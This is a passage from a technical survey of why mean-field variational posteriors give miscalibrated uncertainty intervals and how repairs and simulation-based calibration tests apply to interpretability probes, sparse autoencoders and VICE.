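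The last column matters for VICE's 95% rule for counting an object towards a dimension. A weight that just passes has a mean of 1.645 reported standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the exact standard deviation is 2.3 times the reported one, so the mean is only 0.72 exact standard deviations above zero and the correct probability is about 76%. About one in four objects that barely pass would therefore not belong to the dimension, instead of one in twenty. Being 95% sure would require a reported probability of about 99.99%.

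The correlation of 0.9 here is an assumption. VICE's posterior probably has some correlations, because the similarity of two objects is a sum of products, so a higher weight on one dimension can partly offset a lower weight on a related one. But these correlations could be much weaker than 0.9, and the table shows that a correlation of 0.3 would do little harm.

### A good fit can still have bad intervals

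Margossian and Saul show that the variances can have large errors even when the KL divergence is small. They study the entropy of each distribution, which measures how spread out it is over all the weights together. Entropy differs from the spread of individual weights because correlated weights fill less space than independent weights with the same variances.

The mean-field approximation has two opposing effects on entropy. Shrinking the variances lowers it, and removing the correlations, which Margossian and Saul call "delinkage", raises it. If S is the diagonal matrix of ratios Σᵢᵢ/vᵢ and C is the correlation matrix of the exact posterior, then the exact entropy exceeds the mean-field entropy by

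½ log |S| − ½ log (1/|C|)

where the bars stand for determinants. In the two-weight example, shrinkage lowers the entropy by 1.66 and delinkage raises it by 0.83, both in natural units, for a net loss of 0.83. Margossian and Saul prove that this net loss always equals the KL divergence when the exact posterior is Gaussian. It is also the 1.2 bits that such a pair of weights adds to a variational codelength.

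With many weights, the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose there are 1,000 weights and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The mean-field approximation halves every variance, so its 95% intervals cover about 83%, yet the total KL divergence is only about 3.0, or 0.003 per weight. As the number of weights grows, the divergence per weight goes to zero while the variances stay half as large as they should be. Even an analyst who knew that the ELBO was within 0.003 per weight of its maximum possible value would not know whether the intervals were accurate.

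The same variational posterior can therefore give an accurate codelength but poor intervals for the weights. A description-length probe with these 1,000 weights would have a codelength only about 4.3 bits too long, which is negligible next to the tens of thousands of bits that Voita and Titov report.

Margossian and colleagues prove that every choice of optimisation target involves a compromise. When the exact posterior has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of the marginal variances, the diagonal of Σ⁻¹, and the determinant of Σ, which fixes the entropy of a Gaussian. The usual divergence, KL(q‖p), matches the diagonal of Σ⁻¹. The reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), matches the marginal variances, so in the two-weight example it gives a variance of 1 instead of 0.19. However, it requires averages over the exact posterior, which the analyst cannot compute.

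Margossian and colleagues also study Rényi divergences, a family that runs between the two KL divergences. One member of this family matches the entropy, which gives each weight in the example a variance of 0.44. But the right member depends on the number of weights and their correlations, so the analyst can't choose it in advance. Divergences that compare the slopes of the log densities can fail much worse. With three or more weights, some set a variance to zero or infinity.

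### Posteriors that are not Gaussian

A logistic probe's posterior is not exactly Gaussian, but it comes close with enough data. Han and Yang (2019) prove a version of the variance result for this case in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*. They assume independent observations from a correctly specified, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters. As the sample grows, the mean-field posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Its variances are again the conditional ones, so its centre is right but its intervals are generally too narrow.

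Han and Yang also show that the problem gets worse in models with latent variables, which are unknowns specific to each observation. An SAE has this structure because each input has its own coefficients, while all inputs share one dictionary. A mean-field approximation treats the dictionary as independent of the coefficients, so it computes the uncertainty about the dictionary as if the coefficients were known. If observing the latent variables would double the information about a parameter, the approximation halves that parameter's variance, and a 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time, even if the model has no other parameters. Real SAE dictionaries are too large for their theorem to apply directly, but a mean-field posterior for one would leave out the same kind of dependence.

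In smaller samples, the shrinkage result can fail for individual weights. Margossian and Saul fitted mean-field Gaussians to five posteriors from applied statistics and compared the variances with those from long MCMC runs. They also tested an artificial mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, whose variances they could calculate. The mean-field approximation overestimated some individual variances, such as in a model of test coaching in eight schools. In all six cases, though, it underestimated the variances on average. In the five applied models, the average shrinkage was close to what the Gaussian formula predicts from the posterior's covariance matrix. The shrinkage was far greater in the mixture because the approximation covered only one of the two peaks.

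So the formula seems to be a reasonable guide to average shrinkage when the posterior has a single peak, though it was tested on only five models. It does not guarantee that a particular weight's interval is too narrow. Margossian and colleagues prove their ranking of the divergences for Gaussians, but it held only partly when they tested it on six posteriors. The entropies followed the predicted order in all six, but the variances did so in only three, one of which was a logistic regression.

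### Predictions can be too uncertain

An auditor may care more about the score a probe gives a new input than about individual weights. As with Bayesian last layers, the variance of that score is xᵀΣx for an input with activations x, and the mean-field approximation replaces Σ with a diagonal matrix V of the variances vᵢ. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that the resulting variance, xᵀVx, is often too large on the inputs a model is most likely to see, even though the variances of individual weights are too small.

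The effect already appears in the two-weight example. The exact posterior is widest along the direction (1, 1), in which both weights rise together, and narrowest along (1, −1), in which one rises as the other falls. For inputs of length one, the exact variance of the score is 1.9 along the wide direction and 0.1 along the narrow one. The mean-field variance is 0.19 along both, which is a tenth of the correct value in the wide direction and 1.9 times the correct value in the narrow one.

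These two ratios average exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that the same is true for any Gaussian posterior when the average is taken over the eigenvectors of Σ, the perpendicular directions along which the posterior varies independently. If u is an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue δ, the exact variance along u is δ, and the ratio is uᵀVu/δ, which equals uᵀΣ⁻¹Vu. Summing over all the eigenvectors gives the trace of Σ⁻¹V, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each entry is (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢvᵢ, which equals 1 because the mean-field approximation sets vᵢ to 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. With P weights, the ratios therefore add up to P and average 1, so an approximation that is too narrow in some of these directions must be too wide in others.

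Odgers and colleagues call this result "calibrated" mean-field inference, but it implies nothing about coverage. If the estimated variance for one input is a tenth of the correct value, an inflated estimate for another input doesn't help the auditor.

Which inputs get the inflated variance depends on the training data. The posterior is narrowest in the directions where the data are most informative. In linear regression with a spherical prior, which gives every weight the same variance and no correlations, the narrowest direction is the one in which the training inputs vary most. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance is never too small there. They also prove that the average over the training inputs is never too small. The amount by which it exceeds the exact average is

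(s²α/N) × (trace of Σ − trace of V)

where s² is the noise variance, N is the number of training examples and 1/α is the prior variance of each weight. The trace of Σ is the sum of the marginal variances, which is at least as large as the sum of the mean-field ones. The shrinkage of the individual weights is therefore directly responsible for the excess in the predictions.

The excess also depends on the prior. If the prior variance in the two-weight example is 2, the mean-field approximation overstates the average variance on training inputs by 81%. If the prior variance is 10 and the posterior is the same, the excess is only 9%. With the wider prior, the data must have narrowed the posterior more in the wide direction, so the training inputs include more cases where the mean-field variance is too small.

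### What this means for a linear probe

The problem is worst when a model has many weights and its training inputs vary in only a few directions, as with a probe on a language model. Odgers and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which all the training inputs lie along a single line at the same angle to every axis. The exact posterior is narrow along that line and as wide as the prior everywhere else. Each mean-field variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances along the eigenvectors, so the one narrow direction has less influence as the number of weights grows. In the limit, the mean-field approximation gives the same predictive variance as the prior.

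A less extreme case is closer to the probes of Ying and colleagues, whose activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Suppose the labels reduce the variance from 1 to 0.01 in exactly 100 directions and leave it at 1 in the rest, with those 100 directions spread evenly over the 8,192 activations. Every mean-field variance is then about 0.45. For an input in one of the 100 informative directions, the score's variance is about 45 times too large, and its interval is nearly seven times too wide. For an input in any other direction, the variance is less than half what it should be, and a 95% interval has about 81% coverage.

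An auditor who uses such a probe would get overly cautious answers on statements like the training ones and could get overconfident answers on unusual ones. This is worse than the reverse because a probe is most likely to fail on unusual inputs. Some warning remains in this example, since the reported variance on the unusual input is still 45 times the exact variance on the familiar one. But the mean-field posterior reports the same variance for both inputs, so the auditor cannot use it to tell them apart.

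Odgers and colleagues prove only that the mean-field variance is too small on average when inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, and real activations don't meet that condition. The variance is not too small for every unfamiliar input. For example, a translated or misspelled statement might shift the activations within directions that the training data already covered.

The theorem covers linear regression, but most probes are logistic. If the logistic posterior is close to Gaussian, the same algebra works with each training input weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probe's predicted probability for that input. The average excess then mostly reflects inputs near the probe's decision boundary, because inputs classified with near certainty get little weight. This extension is an approximation that the proof does not cover.

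Rescaling the whole posterior does not solve the problem. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning often multiply the variances by a constant T, called the temperature, and values below 1 often improve predictions. In the two-weight example, T would have to be 0.53 to correct the narrow direction and 10 to correct the wide one. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in regressions on several real data sets, using 500 fixed features so that they could calculate the exact posterior. The temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for ordinary test inputs and higher, often above 1, for inputs they had chosen to differ from the training data. An auditor who tunes the temperature on familiar statements would therefore worsen overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

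Correcting only the marginal variances would not work either. The example with Bayesian last layers showed that a diagonal matrix with the right variances can still give the wrong variance for the score, so accurate intervals for predictions also require the covariances.

### When mean-field variances are accurate

The mean-field variance of a weight equals its marginal variance multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the weight's posterior variance that a linear prediction from all the other weights explains. The approximation is therefore accurate when R² is small for the weights the analyst cares about. R² can be large even when every pairwise correlation is small. For example, if a weight has a correlation of 0.1 with each of 50 other weights that are independent of each other, R² is 0.5 and the mean-field approximation halves the variance.

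Mukherjee, Sen and Sen (2023), in *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that mean-field variances can be accurate even with very many weights. They study linear regressions in which the numbers of observations and weights both grow, and they estimate the prior from the data. Under their conditions, the mean-field posterior converges to the exact one in a sense strong enough that its variances are right on average over the weights and its credible intervals have the right coverage on average. They describe this as "in sharp contrast to the folklore" that variational inference underestimates variances.

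It does not contradict the Gaussian result, because their conditions limit the dependence between the weights. If X is the matrix of inputs and s² is the noise variance, the main conditions are:

- The eigenvalues of XᵀX/s² stay between two positive constants, so the data are informative in every direction but never settle the weights completely.
- The sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX/s² becomes small relative to the number of weights, so the inputs have little overlap in total.
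- The mean-field optimisation has one clearly best solution.

A standard probe fails the first condition because, with about 1,200 labelled statements and 8,192 weights, XᵀX has at least 6,992 zero eigenvalues. The second condition is also hard to meet. When the entries of X are independent random numbers, it requires many more observations than weights, and activations are far from independent. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work showing that the mean-field approximation can be "grossly inaccurate" in some high-dimensional problems where most weights are nonzero.

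Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average across weights. A small share of the weights could still have badly wrong intervals, which matters to an auditor, who often chooses to report a weight because it stands out. For this part of their work, Mukherjee and colleagues show simulations that compare posterior means with those from MCMC and find close agreement. But the mean-field approximation gets the centre right even in the two-weight example, so only the theorem supports the interval widths.

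A researcher can sometimes make the weights less dependent by changing coordinates. In the example, the sum and difference of the two correlated weights are independent, so a mean-field approximation in those coordinates would be exact. In linear regression with a spherical prior, the equivalent step is to rotate the activations onto their principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, before fitting the probe. The posterior covariance is diagonal in those coordinates, and rotating it back gives the exact covariance of the original weights. For a logistic probe, the rotation would probably remove much of the dependence but not all. The equivalent for VICE is less clear, because its dimensions get their meaning from the coordinates in which the weights are non-negative and mostly zero.

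### Recovering the variance from how the means respond

Since the mean-field approximation often gets the means right, a researcher can try to work out the variances from the means. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015), in *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, adapted a method for this from statistical physics. It relies on an exact relationship between the posterior's variances and how sensitive its means are to small changes in the posterior. Suppose the analyst adds a small term t·w₁ to the log posterior, which tilts the posterior towards larger values of w₁. The exact posterior mean of any weight wⱼ then changes with t at a rate equal to the posterior covariance of w₁ and wⱼ. For w₁ itself, this rate is the marginal variance.

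The linear response method uses the same relationship but replaces the exact means with the mean-field ones. In the two-weight example, the tilt initially moves the mean of w₁ by 0.19t, which is the mean-field variance times t. The mean of w₂ then moves by 0.9 times as much, because the best approximation for each weight depends on the mean of the other. This moves the mean of w₁ again, by 0.81 times its first shift, and so on. The total is

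0.19t × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = t

so the estimated variance of w₁ is 1, which is correct. The mean of w₂ ends up moving by 0.9t, which is the correct covariance. With both, the auditor can also recover the correct predictive variances of 1.9 and 0.1.

In practice, the analyst doesn't have to follow these steps or refit the model. The estimated covariance matrix is

G H⁻¹ Gᵀ

where H contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence with respect to the parameters of the variational posterior, and G contains the first derivatives of the means with respect to the same parameters.

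Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, explain that the method assumes the mean-field means are accurate and stay accurate when the posterior is tilted slightly. Both assumptions hold exactly for a Gaussian posterior. For other posteriors, Giordano and colleagues know of no practical way to check these assumptions except to compare the results with MCMC or another slow, accurate method. In one of their examples, two correlated weights have a posterior with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The mean-field means respond too weakly to the tilt, and the corrected variance is much better than the mean-field one but still not exact.

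The optimiser also has to reach a true local optimum, or the estimates may be unreliable and the covariance matrix may be invalid. Giordano and colleagues report that common algorithms often stop too early unless they run for a long time with strict stopping rules. This could be a problem for VICE because it uses random draws during training and stops once the number of dimensions has stayed the same for long enough, which can happen while the means are still changing.

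The size of H is another obstacle. For a probe with 8,192 weights, H has 16,384 rows and columns, which is manageable. For VICE on the THINGS data, it would have about 164,000 rows and columns, or 27 billion entries. Giordano and colleagues suggest an iterative algorithm that avoids storing the whole matrix but solves a separate problem for each quantity of interest. That would be practical for a few doubtful weights, but would take much more computation for all 82,000.

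The method is useful even when an analyst doesn't fully trust its output. If the corrected variances differ a lot from the mean-field ones, then the mean-field approximation gets at least some variances or covariances wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both calculations start from the same optimum and could share its errors. In particular, a small tilt around one solution does not reveal solutions that the optimiser never found.

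### Recovering the variance by reweighting the data

Han and Yang propose a different repair, the variational weighted likelihood bootstrap. The researcher gives each observation a random weight, drawn independently from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, such as the standard exponential. An observation with a weight of 2 counts as if it had occurred twice. The researcher refits the mean-field approximation to the reweighted data, records only its mean, and repeats the process with new random weights. The spread of the recorded means then replaces the mean-field variance. The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel.

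Refitting the mean-field approximation to reweighted data and recording its mean each time gives the right covariances because, in large samples, that mean is very close to the maximum likelihood estimate. Reweighting the data spreads this estimate about as widely as the exact posterior, and correlated parameters move together. The method uses only the means, so errors in the mean-field variances don't affect it.

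Han and Yang's guarantee for the bootstrap needs the same conditions as their result on mean-field variances, including a fixed number of parameters and a sample large enough for the data to overwhelm the prior. A full-sized probe does not have enough data for this. In linear regression with a spherical prior centred on zero, the estimated weights have no component in any direction that the training inputs do not cover, however the researcher reweights those inputs. Every refit gives zero in that direction, so the bootstrap variance there is zero, whereas the exact posterior is as wide as the prior. For a probe with 8,192 weights trained on 1,200 statements, the bootstrap could therefore understate uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs even more than the mean-field approximation does.

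The bootstrap is much better suited to a probe with a handful of weights, such as the one-weight falsehood probe, and there it has an advantage over linear response. In Huggins and Miller's example, where the model assumes too little variation in the data, linear response would reproduce the exact posterior's standard deviation of 0.1. The means of reweighted samples would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, because they reflect how much the data actually vary, and an interval based on them would cover the true mean about 95% of the time. Han and Yang's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the model is correct. The bootstrap's interval is far from the exact posterior's, but that difference would be an improvement for an auditor who cares about coverage.

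## Tests on simulated data with known answers

The formulas for mean-field variance assume that the posterior is close to Gaussian and that the optimiser finds the best approximation. A simulation test needs neither assumption. The researcher picks the true values, simulates data from them, runs the method, and checks how often its intervals contain those values. The evidence here comes from statistics rather than interpretability, but the same procedure would work for a probe or an SAE.

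Testing inference software on a single simulated data set shows very little about whether it works correctly. Suppose the true value is 1.5, the prior is a standard Gaussian, and one measurement with a noise standard deviation of 1 comes out at 0. None of these values is unusual. The exact posterior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 1.4 and misses the true value. Software with a bug that makes every standard deviation ten times too large would report an interval from −14 to 14, which contains the true value, and so would appear to succeed. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use a similar example to argue for repeating the test many times, with true values drawn from the prior. Their procedure, simulation-based calibration (SBC), refines a method that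 Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed in 2006.

### How simulation-based calibration works

Take the one-weight falsehood probe, p(false) = σ(w·s), with a standard Gaussian prior on w and 200 statements. The steps are:

1. Draw a true weight from the prior.
2. Simulate a label for each statement, using σ(w·s) as the probability that it is false.
3. Fit the variational posterior to these labels, exactly as in the real analysis.
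4. Draw 99 values from the variational posterior and count how many are below the true weight. This count, from 0 to 99, is the true weight's rank.
5. Repeat all of this, perhaps 1,000 times, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

With exact inference, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from random variation. This follows from Bayes' theorem. The first two steps produce a weight w and labels D with probability p(w) p(D | w), which equals p(D) p(w | D). The same pair could therefore have come from drawing the labels first and then drawing the weight from the exact posterior. So, given the labels, the true weight is a draw from that posterior. If the other 99 values also come from it, the true weight is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. This is true for every set of labels, so it is also true for all of them together.

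A flat histogram means that intervals at every level, not just 95%, have the right coverage on average over the prior. When the histogram isn't flat, its shape shows what is wrong:

- A U shape means that the stated posteriors are too narrow on average. The true value often lies outside nearly all the draws, so its rank is close to 0 or 99.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A slope means that they are off-centre. If the method's estimates are too low, the true values tend to have high ranks.

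Successive MCMC draws resemble each other, which can also produce spikes at the ends of the rank histogram, so researchers thin the draws before computing ranks, for example by keeping only every tenth one. Draws from a variational posterior are independent and don't need thinning.

In the example with two weights whose posterior correlation is 0.9, about 39% of true values fall outside the mean-field posterior's 95% interval. Over 1,000 simulations, about 197 true values would fall in each 2.5% tail instead of 25, and the middle of the histogram would be less than half its proper height. Twenty simulations would usually be enough to notice the problem, since about eight true values would fall outside the interval instead of one. A correlation of 0.3 is much harder to detect because it lowers coverage only to about 94%. Detecting this reliably by counting true values outside the interval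 would take roughly 3,000 simulations.

Talts and colleagues tested automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI), a mean-field method in the statistical software Stan, on a simple linear regression with 10,000 simulations. ADVI drastically underestimated the slope, so its histogram was heavily lopsided. Stan's MCMC algorithm passed the same test. The Gaussian theory implies that a mean-field approximation should get the posterior's centre about right in such a simple model, so the optimiser may have stopped too early. Simulation-based calibration can catch such a failure because it tests the whole procedure, including the stopping rule.

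### A variational version that tests only for bias

Yao and colleagues adapted simulation-based calibration (SBC) for variational inference in 2018. A method passes SBC's test for a flat histogram only if its variational posterior is a good approximation. They considered this too strict, because a poor approximation can still have an accurate centre. Their version, VSBC, therefore tests only whether the histogram is symmetric. An asymmetric histogram indicates that the centre of the variational posterior is biased.

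Passing VSBC is therefore no evidence that the uncertainty intervals are the right width. The 0.9 example would pass because its histogram is a symmetric U, even though its 95% intervals contain the true value 61% of the time.

In one experiment, Yao and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from a linear regression with 100 inputs and 10,000 observations and fitted each with ADVI. Of the three quantities they examined, two regression weights passed the symmetry test, and the noise standard deviation failed because ADVI overestimated it. But the histograms were U-shaped, which the researchers attribute to underestimated variance. An auditor who read only the test results for the weights would miss this problem, which is visible in the histograms.

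Like a full-sized probe, another of their experiments has far more inputs than observations. It uses logistic regression to classify leukaemia samples from 7,129 gene measurements on 72 patients, with a prior that pulls most weights towards zero. For the weight with the largest posterior mean, the exact posterior had two peaks, one of them a spike at zero. ADVI found only the spike and badly underestimated the weight. The weight still passed VSBC because the prior is symmetric around zero, so across simulated data sets ADVI missed positive and negative weights equally often and the errors cancelled.

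### Checking one data set with Pareto k-hat

SBC and VSBC average over all the data sets that the model could produce, but an auditor has only one. Yao and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for a single data set. It starts with draws from the variational posterior q and computes a ratio for each:

r = p(w, D) / q(w)

Computing the ratio does not require the evidence. If q were exact, all the ratios would be equal. If q is too narrow, a few draws from its tails have very large ratios, because the exact posterior has far more probability there than q.

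The diagnostic measures how heavy this tail of large ratios is. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios and reports its shape parameter, k-hat, which is larger for heavier tails. The variance of the ratios is infinite when k-hat is above 0.5. Yao and colleagues consider q close enough to the exact posterior when k-hat is below 0.5 and imperfect but usable between 0.5 and 0.7. They advise changing the variational method or switching to MCMC when k-hat is above 0.7.

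When k-hat is below 0.7, they also recommend using the ratios to correct the approximation. The analyst smooths the largest ratios so that one or two draws don't dominate, then gives more weight to draws with larger ratios. The threshold is 0.7 because above it this correction needs an impractical number of draws.

In the linear regression, k-hat was 0.61 for one simulated data set when the optimiser ran until the ELBO had almost stopped changing. With Stan's default stopping rule, it rose to 4.4. In the leukaemia example it was 9.8. Yao and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression with two inputs and increased the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.99. K-hat rose with the correlation, and once k-hat exceeded about 0.7, the estimated means and variances were no longer reliable. The model's predictions on new data still improved, because correlated inputs made prediction easier,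 so judging the approximation by its predictions would have wrongly suggested that it was getting better.

The uncorrected intervals can be miscalibrated even when k-hat is below 0.7. In the two-weight example, the exact posterior has a variance of 1.9 along its widest direction, and the mean-field approximation q has a variance of 0.19. At a distance u along this direction, the ratio of the exact density to q grows like exp[½(1/0.19 − 1/1.9)u²], while the density of q shrinks like exp[−½u²/0.19]. The average of the ratio raised to the power a is therefore finite only if a is below 1/0.9, and k, the reciprocal of this limit, is 0.9. For any positive correlation between two such weights, the same calculation gives a k equal to the correlation. A pair with a correlation of 0.7 is right at the threshold, yet its nominal 95% intervals cover only 84%. An auditor with a k-hat of 0.65 should report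 intervals from the corrected draws.

K-hat can also be too pessimistic or miss a problem. It assesses the approximation to the joint distribution of all the weights, so it usually rises with their number, and a probe with 8,192 weights could fail even if the one weight the auditor reports has an accurate interval. Computing k-hat for one weight at a time does not work, because the exact distribution of a single weight is usually unknown. K-hat can miss a problem because it depends only on regions that q samples. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80% of its probability in one peak and 20% in another far away. If q matches the larger peak, every ratio is about 0.8 and k is zero, a perfect score. SBC has a better chance of exposing the missing peak because its true values come from the prior, so some of them fall in the peak that the optimiser missed.

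### Running SBC near the observed data

SBC also depends heavily on the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and checking models, notes that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not at any single parameter value. A method can be overconfident for some true values and underconfident for others and still produce a flat histogram. A method can also fail SBC because of extreme true values, drawn from the prior, that the real data rule out.

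Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, suggest drawing the "true" value from the posterior fitted to the real data instead. The researcher simulates a new data set from that value, fits the model to the real and simulated data together, and records the rank of the true value in the new posterior. The argument for flat histograms still applies, with the posterior from the real data taking the place of the prior.

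One test of posterior simulation-based calibration (SBC) used a model of 50 groups with five observations each, fitted by MCMC. The sampler had trouble only in a small part of the range that the prior allowed. Posterior SBC detected this problem, but ordinary SBC missed it even with many simulations. In a second test, on a model of predator and prey populations, ordinary SBC showed a problem that disappeared once the simulations were restricted to values consistent with the observed data.

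The starting posterior normally comes from the method under test. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because an error in either fit should disturb the ranks. For a mean-field approximation, though, the test understates the error. In the 0.9 example, if the prior is weak and the simulated data set has the same inputs as the real one, about 27% of the true values would fall outside the stated 95% interval instead of 39%, because the true values come from a distribution that is already too narrow. The U shape would still be obvious, but an auditor should not take the coverage from posterior SBC as the coverage of the original interval.

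### What a flat histogram can miss

SBC needs a single number to rank, and most researchers rank each parameter separately. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that, with this choice, a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes for every parameter.

They recommend ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, namely the joint likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data computed at the true value and at each draw. In a test with two unknown means and three observations, it took a handful of simulations to detect a posterior that was equal to the prior, and about 20 to detect one that ignored a single observation. When the posterior ignored one of 20 observations, the joint likelihood showed little sign of the error even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored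 observation alone revealed it fairly quickly.

Modrák and colleagues also tested a posterior with the right variance for each parameter but no correlation between them. Ranking the parameters one at a time did not detect the error, and the joint likelihood was the first quantity to show serious problems. A repair that corrects only the marginal variances of a mean-field posterior could therefore pass the one-parameter checks while still missing the correlations.

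The auditor should also rank the quantities that will be reported. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the mean-field 95% interval for the sum of the two weights covers the true value only about 46% of the time, so the histogram for the sum would be a deep U. The interval for their difference covers the true value more than 99% of the time, so its histogram would have a hump in the middle. A probe's score for a new statement also combines weights, and the histograms for individual weights don't show whether the score's interval is too narrow or too wide.

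With thousands of parameters, some histograms will look uneven by chance, and correcting for the number of tests makes each test less sensitive. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, add that a p-value does not measure the size of the miscalibration. They train a classifier to distinguish true values from posterior draws, given the simulated data. If the posterior is exact, no classifier can do better than chance. Otherwise, the classifier's performance on held-out simulations gives a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions. This method may suit a full-sized probe better than 8,192 histograms, but a weak classifier could miss a real difference.

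None of these choices lets SBC detect that the model is wrong, because SBC simulates its data from that model. The exact posteriors in Huggins and Miller's example would pass SBC, although the model assumes far too little variation in the data.

### Recalibrating intervals by refitting simulated data

A researcher who knows from simulations how far off the intervals are can try to correct them. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (Savitsky and Gershunskaya, 2024) does this for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly employment estimates, which cover many combinations of industry and region. MCMC can be too slow for the monthly schedule, so the bureau uses ADVI.

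Their method fits the model once, draws many sets of parameter values from the variational posterior, treats each set as the truth, and simulates a data set from it. It then refits the model to every simulated data set and computes

T = (m − θ) / √v

for each region, where θ is the simulated truth and m and v are the mean and variance from the refit. If the variances are right, T has a standard deviation of about 1. A standard deviation of 2 means that the errors are typically twice as large as the method states.

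Savitsky and Gershunskaya multiply the variance by the standard deviation of T rather than by the variance of T, which would be the more obvious correction. They reason that the simulated truths also came from a posterior with the wrong variance, so the discrepancy contains the error twice. They then form intervals both by stretching or shrinking the variational draws and by the pivot method, which takes its quantiles from the simulated values of T and so does not rely on the shape of the variational posterior.

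They report coverage for 50% intervals, averaged over regions:

| Test | Original | Rescaled draws | Pivot method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, 150 simulated regions | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Complex model, 166 regions | 63% | 56% | 55% |
| Complex model fitted to 12 months of real data | 57–60% | 52–55% | 50–53% |

The original intervals were too wide, not too narrow as Savitsky and Gershunskaya had expected, and the correction shortened them. Their models are hierarchical, so the regions share parameters that control how much they differ. Yao and colleagues also found intervals that were too wide in the eight-schools model of test coaching, and traced this to ADVI overestimating how much the schools differed. An auditor therefore can't correct mean-field intervals simply by widening them all.

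The correction assumes that the model is right, at least with enough data, and that the variational means are accurate apart from a constant bias. Even in the last row of the table, the true values are simulated from models fitted to the real data, so the results do not show how often the intervals contained actual employment. They are also weak evidence about 95% intervals, which depend more on the tails.

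The rule for sizing the correction may not apply to probes. In the two-weight example with a weak prior, the error of a refit does not depend on how widely the simulated truths were spread, so the discrepancy contains the variance error only once. T has a standard deviation of 2.3. Multiplying the variance by 2.3 would raise coverage from 61% to about 80%, while multiplying it by 5.3, the variance of T, would raise coverage to 95%. Anyone who adapts the method should test the corrected intervals on new simulations, as Savitsky and Gershunskaya did.

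### Conformal recalibration

Conformal prediction turns any score into a region with guaranteed coverage. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) applies it to amortised variational inference, in which researchers train a neural network once to produce an approximate posterior q for any data set. The paper's method, CANVI, simulates many pairs of true values θ and data sets x and computes the score 1/q(θ | x) for each pair. The score is high when q gives the true value little probability. To get 95% regions, CANVI finds the threshold that about 95% of the scores fall below. For new data, the region contains every θ whose score is below that threshold.

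This works for the same reason SBC does. If the new data set and its true value come from the same process as the simulated pairs, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the simulated ones. Coverage is therefore at least 95% on average, however bad the approximation is.

For a model of a fluctuating time series, the 95% regions of a network trained on the ELBO contained the true values only 4% of the time, and correcting them with CANVI raised this to 95%. For a model of the light from galaxies, CANVI raised coverage from 68% to 95%, but the original approximation was so concentrated that the corrected region was too large to be informative, with an infinite estimated volume. A network trained on an objective that instead penalises missing parts of the posterior already had 95% coverage and needed very little correction.

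These approximations were more flexible than mean-field ones, which can also get the posterior's shape wrong. In the two-weight example, the mean-field density is the same in every direction, so a conformal region would be a circle. The exact posterior is a long, narrow ellipse, and to contain 95% of it, the circle would need about 2.8 times the area of the best region. The circle would have the right coverage but include many pairs of weights that the data rule out.

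CANVI also uses one threshold for all data sets, so its regions may cover too often for some and not often enough for others. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold to the data. One version divides the simulated data sets into groups with similar scores and calibrates each group separately. The other converts each score into its quantile under the approximate posterior for that data set. In eight of ten benchmark problems with nominal 90% regions, these versions brought coverage for individual data sets closer to 90% than earlier methods did. In one of the other two, a predator–prey model, CANVI's single threshold did better. Cabezas and colleagues still assume that the prior is known and the simulator is right.

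Amortisation makes this practical, because each simulated pair needs only one pass through a trained network. VICE has no such network, so every simulated data set would require a full new fit. An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients for any input directly, so the coefficients of a variational SAE could be good candidates for CANVI if researchers could simulate realistic activations with known coefficients.

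### A planted-feature test for probes and dictionaries

For a probe, the simulation can use the real network's activations. The probe's model describes the labels given the activations, so only the labels have to be simulated. This keeps the correlations between activations, which largely determine the mean-field error. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Record the activations for the 1,200 or so statements in the audit, along with a separate set of unusual ones, such as translated or misspelled statements.
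2. Draw a full list of weights θ from the prior. This is the planted feature.
3. Label each of the 1,200 statements "false" with probability σ(θᵀx).
4. Fit the variational probe with the same code, settings and stopping rule as in the real audit.
5. Draw 99 lists of weights from the variational posterior. Record the rank of the joint likelihood, of a few weights chosen in advance, and of the score θᵀx for some familiar and some unusual statements.
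6. Repeat 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate the coverage of a 95% interval to within about 1.4 percentage points.

If the mean-field theory describes probes well, the histograms for familiar statements should have a hump, and many of those for unusual statements should be U-shaped. Ranking only individual weights would not reveal this difference.

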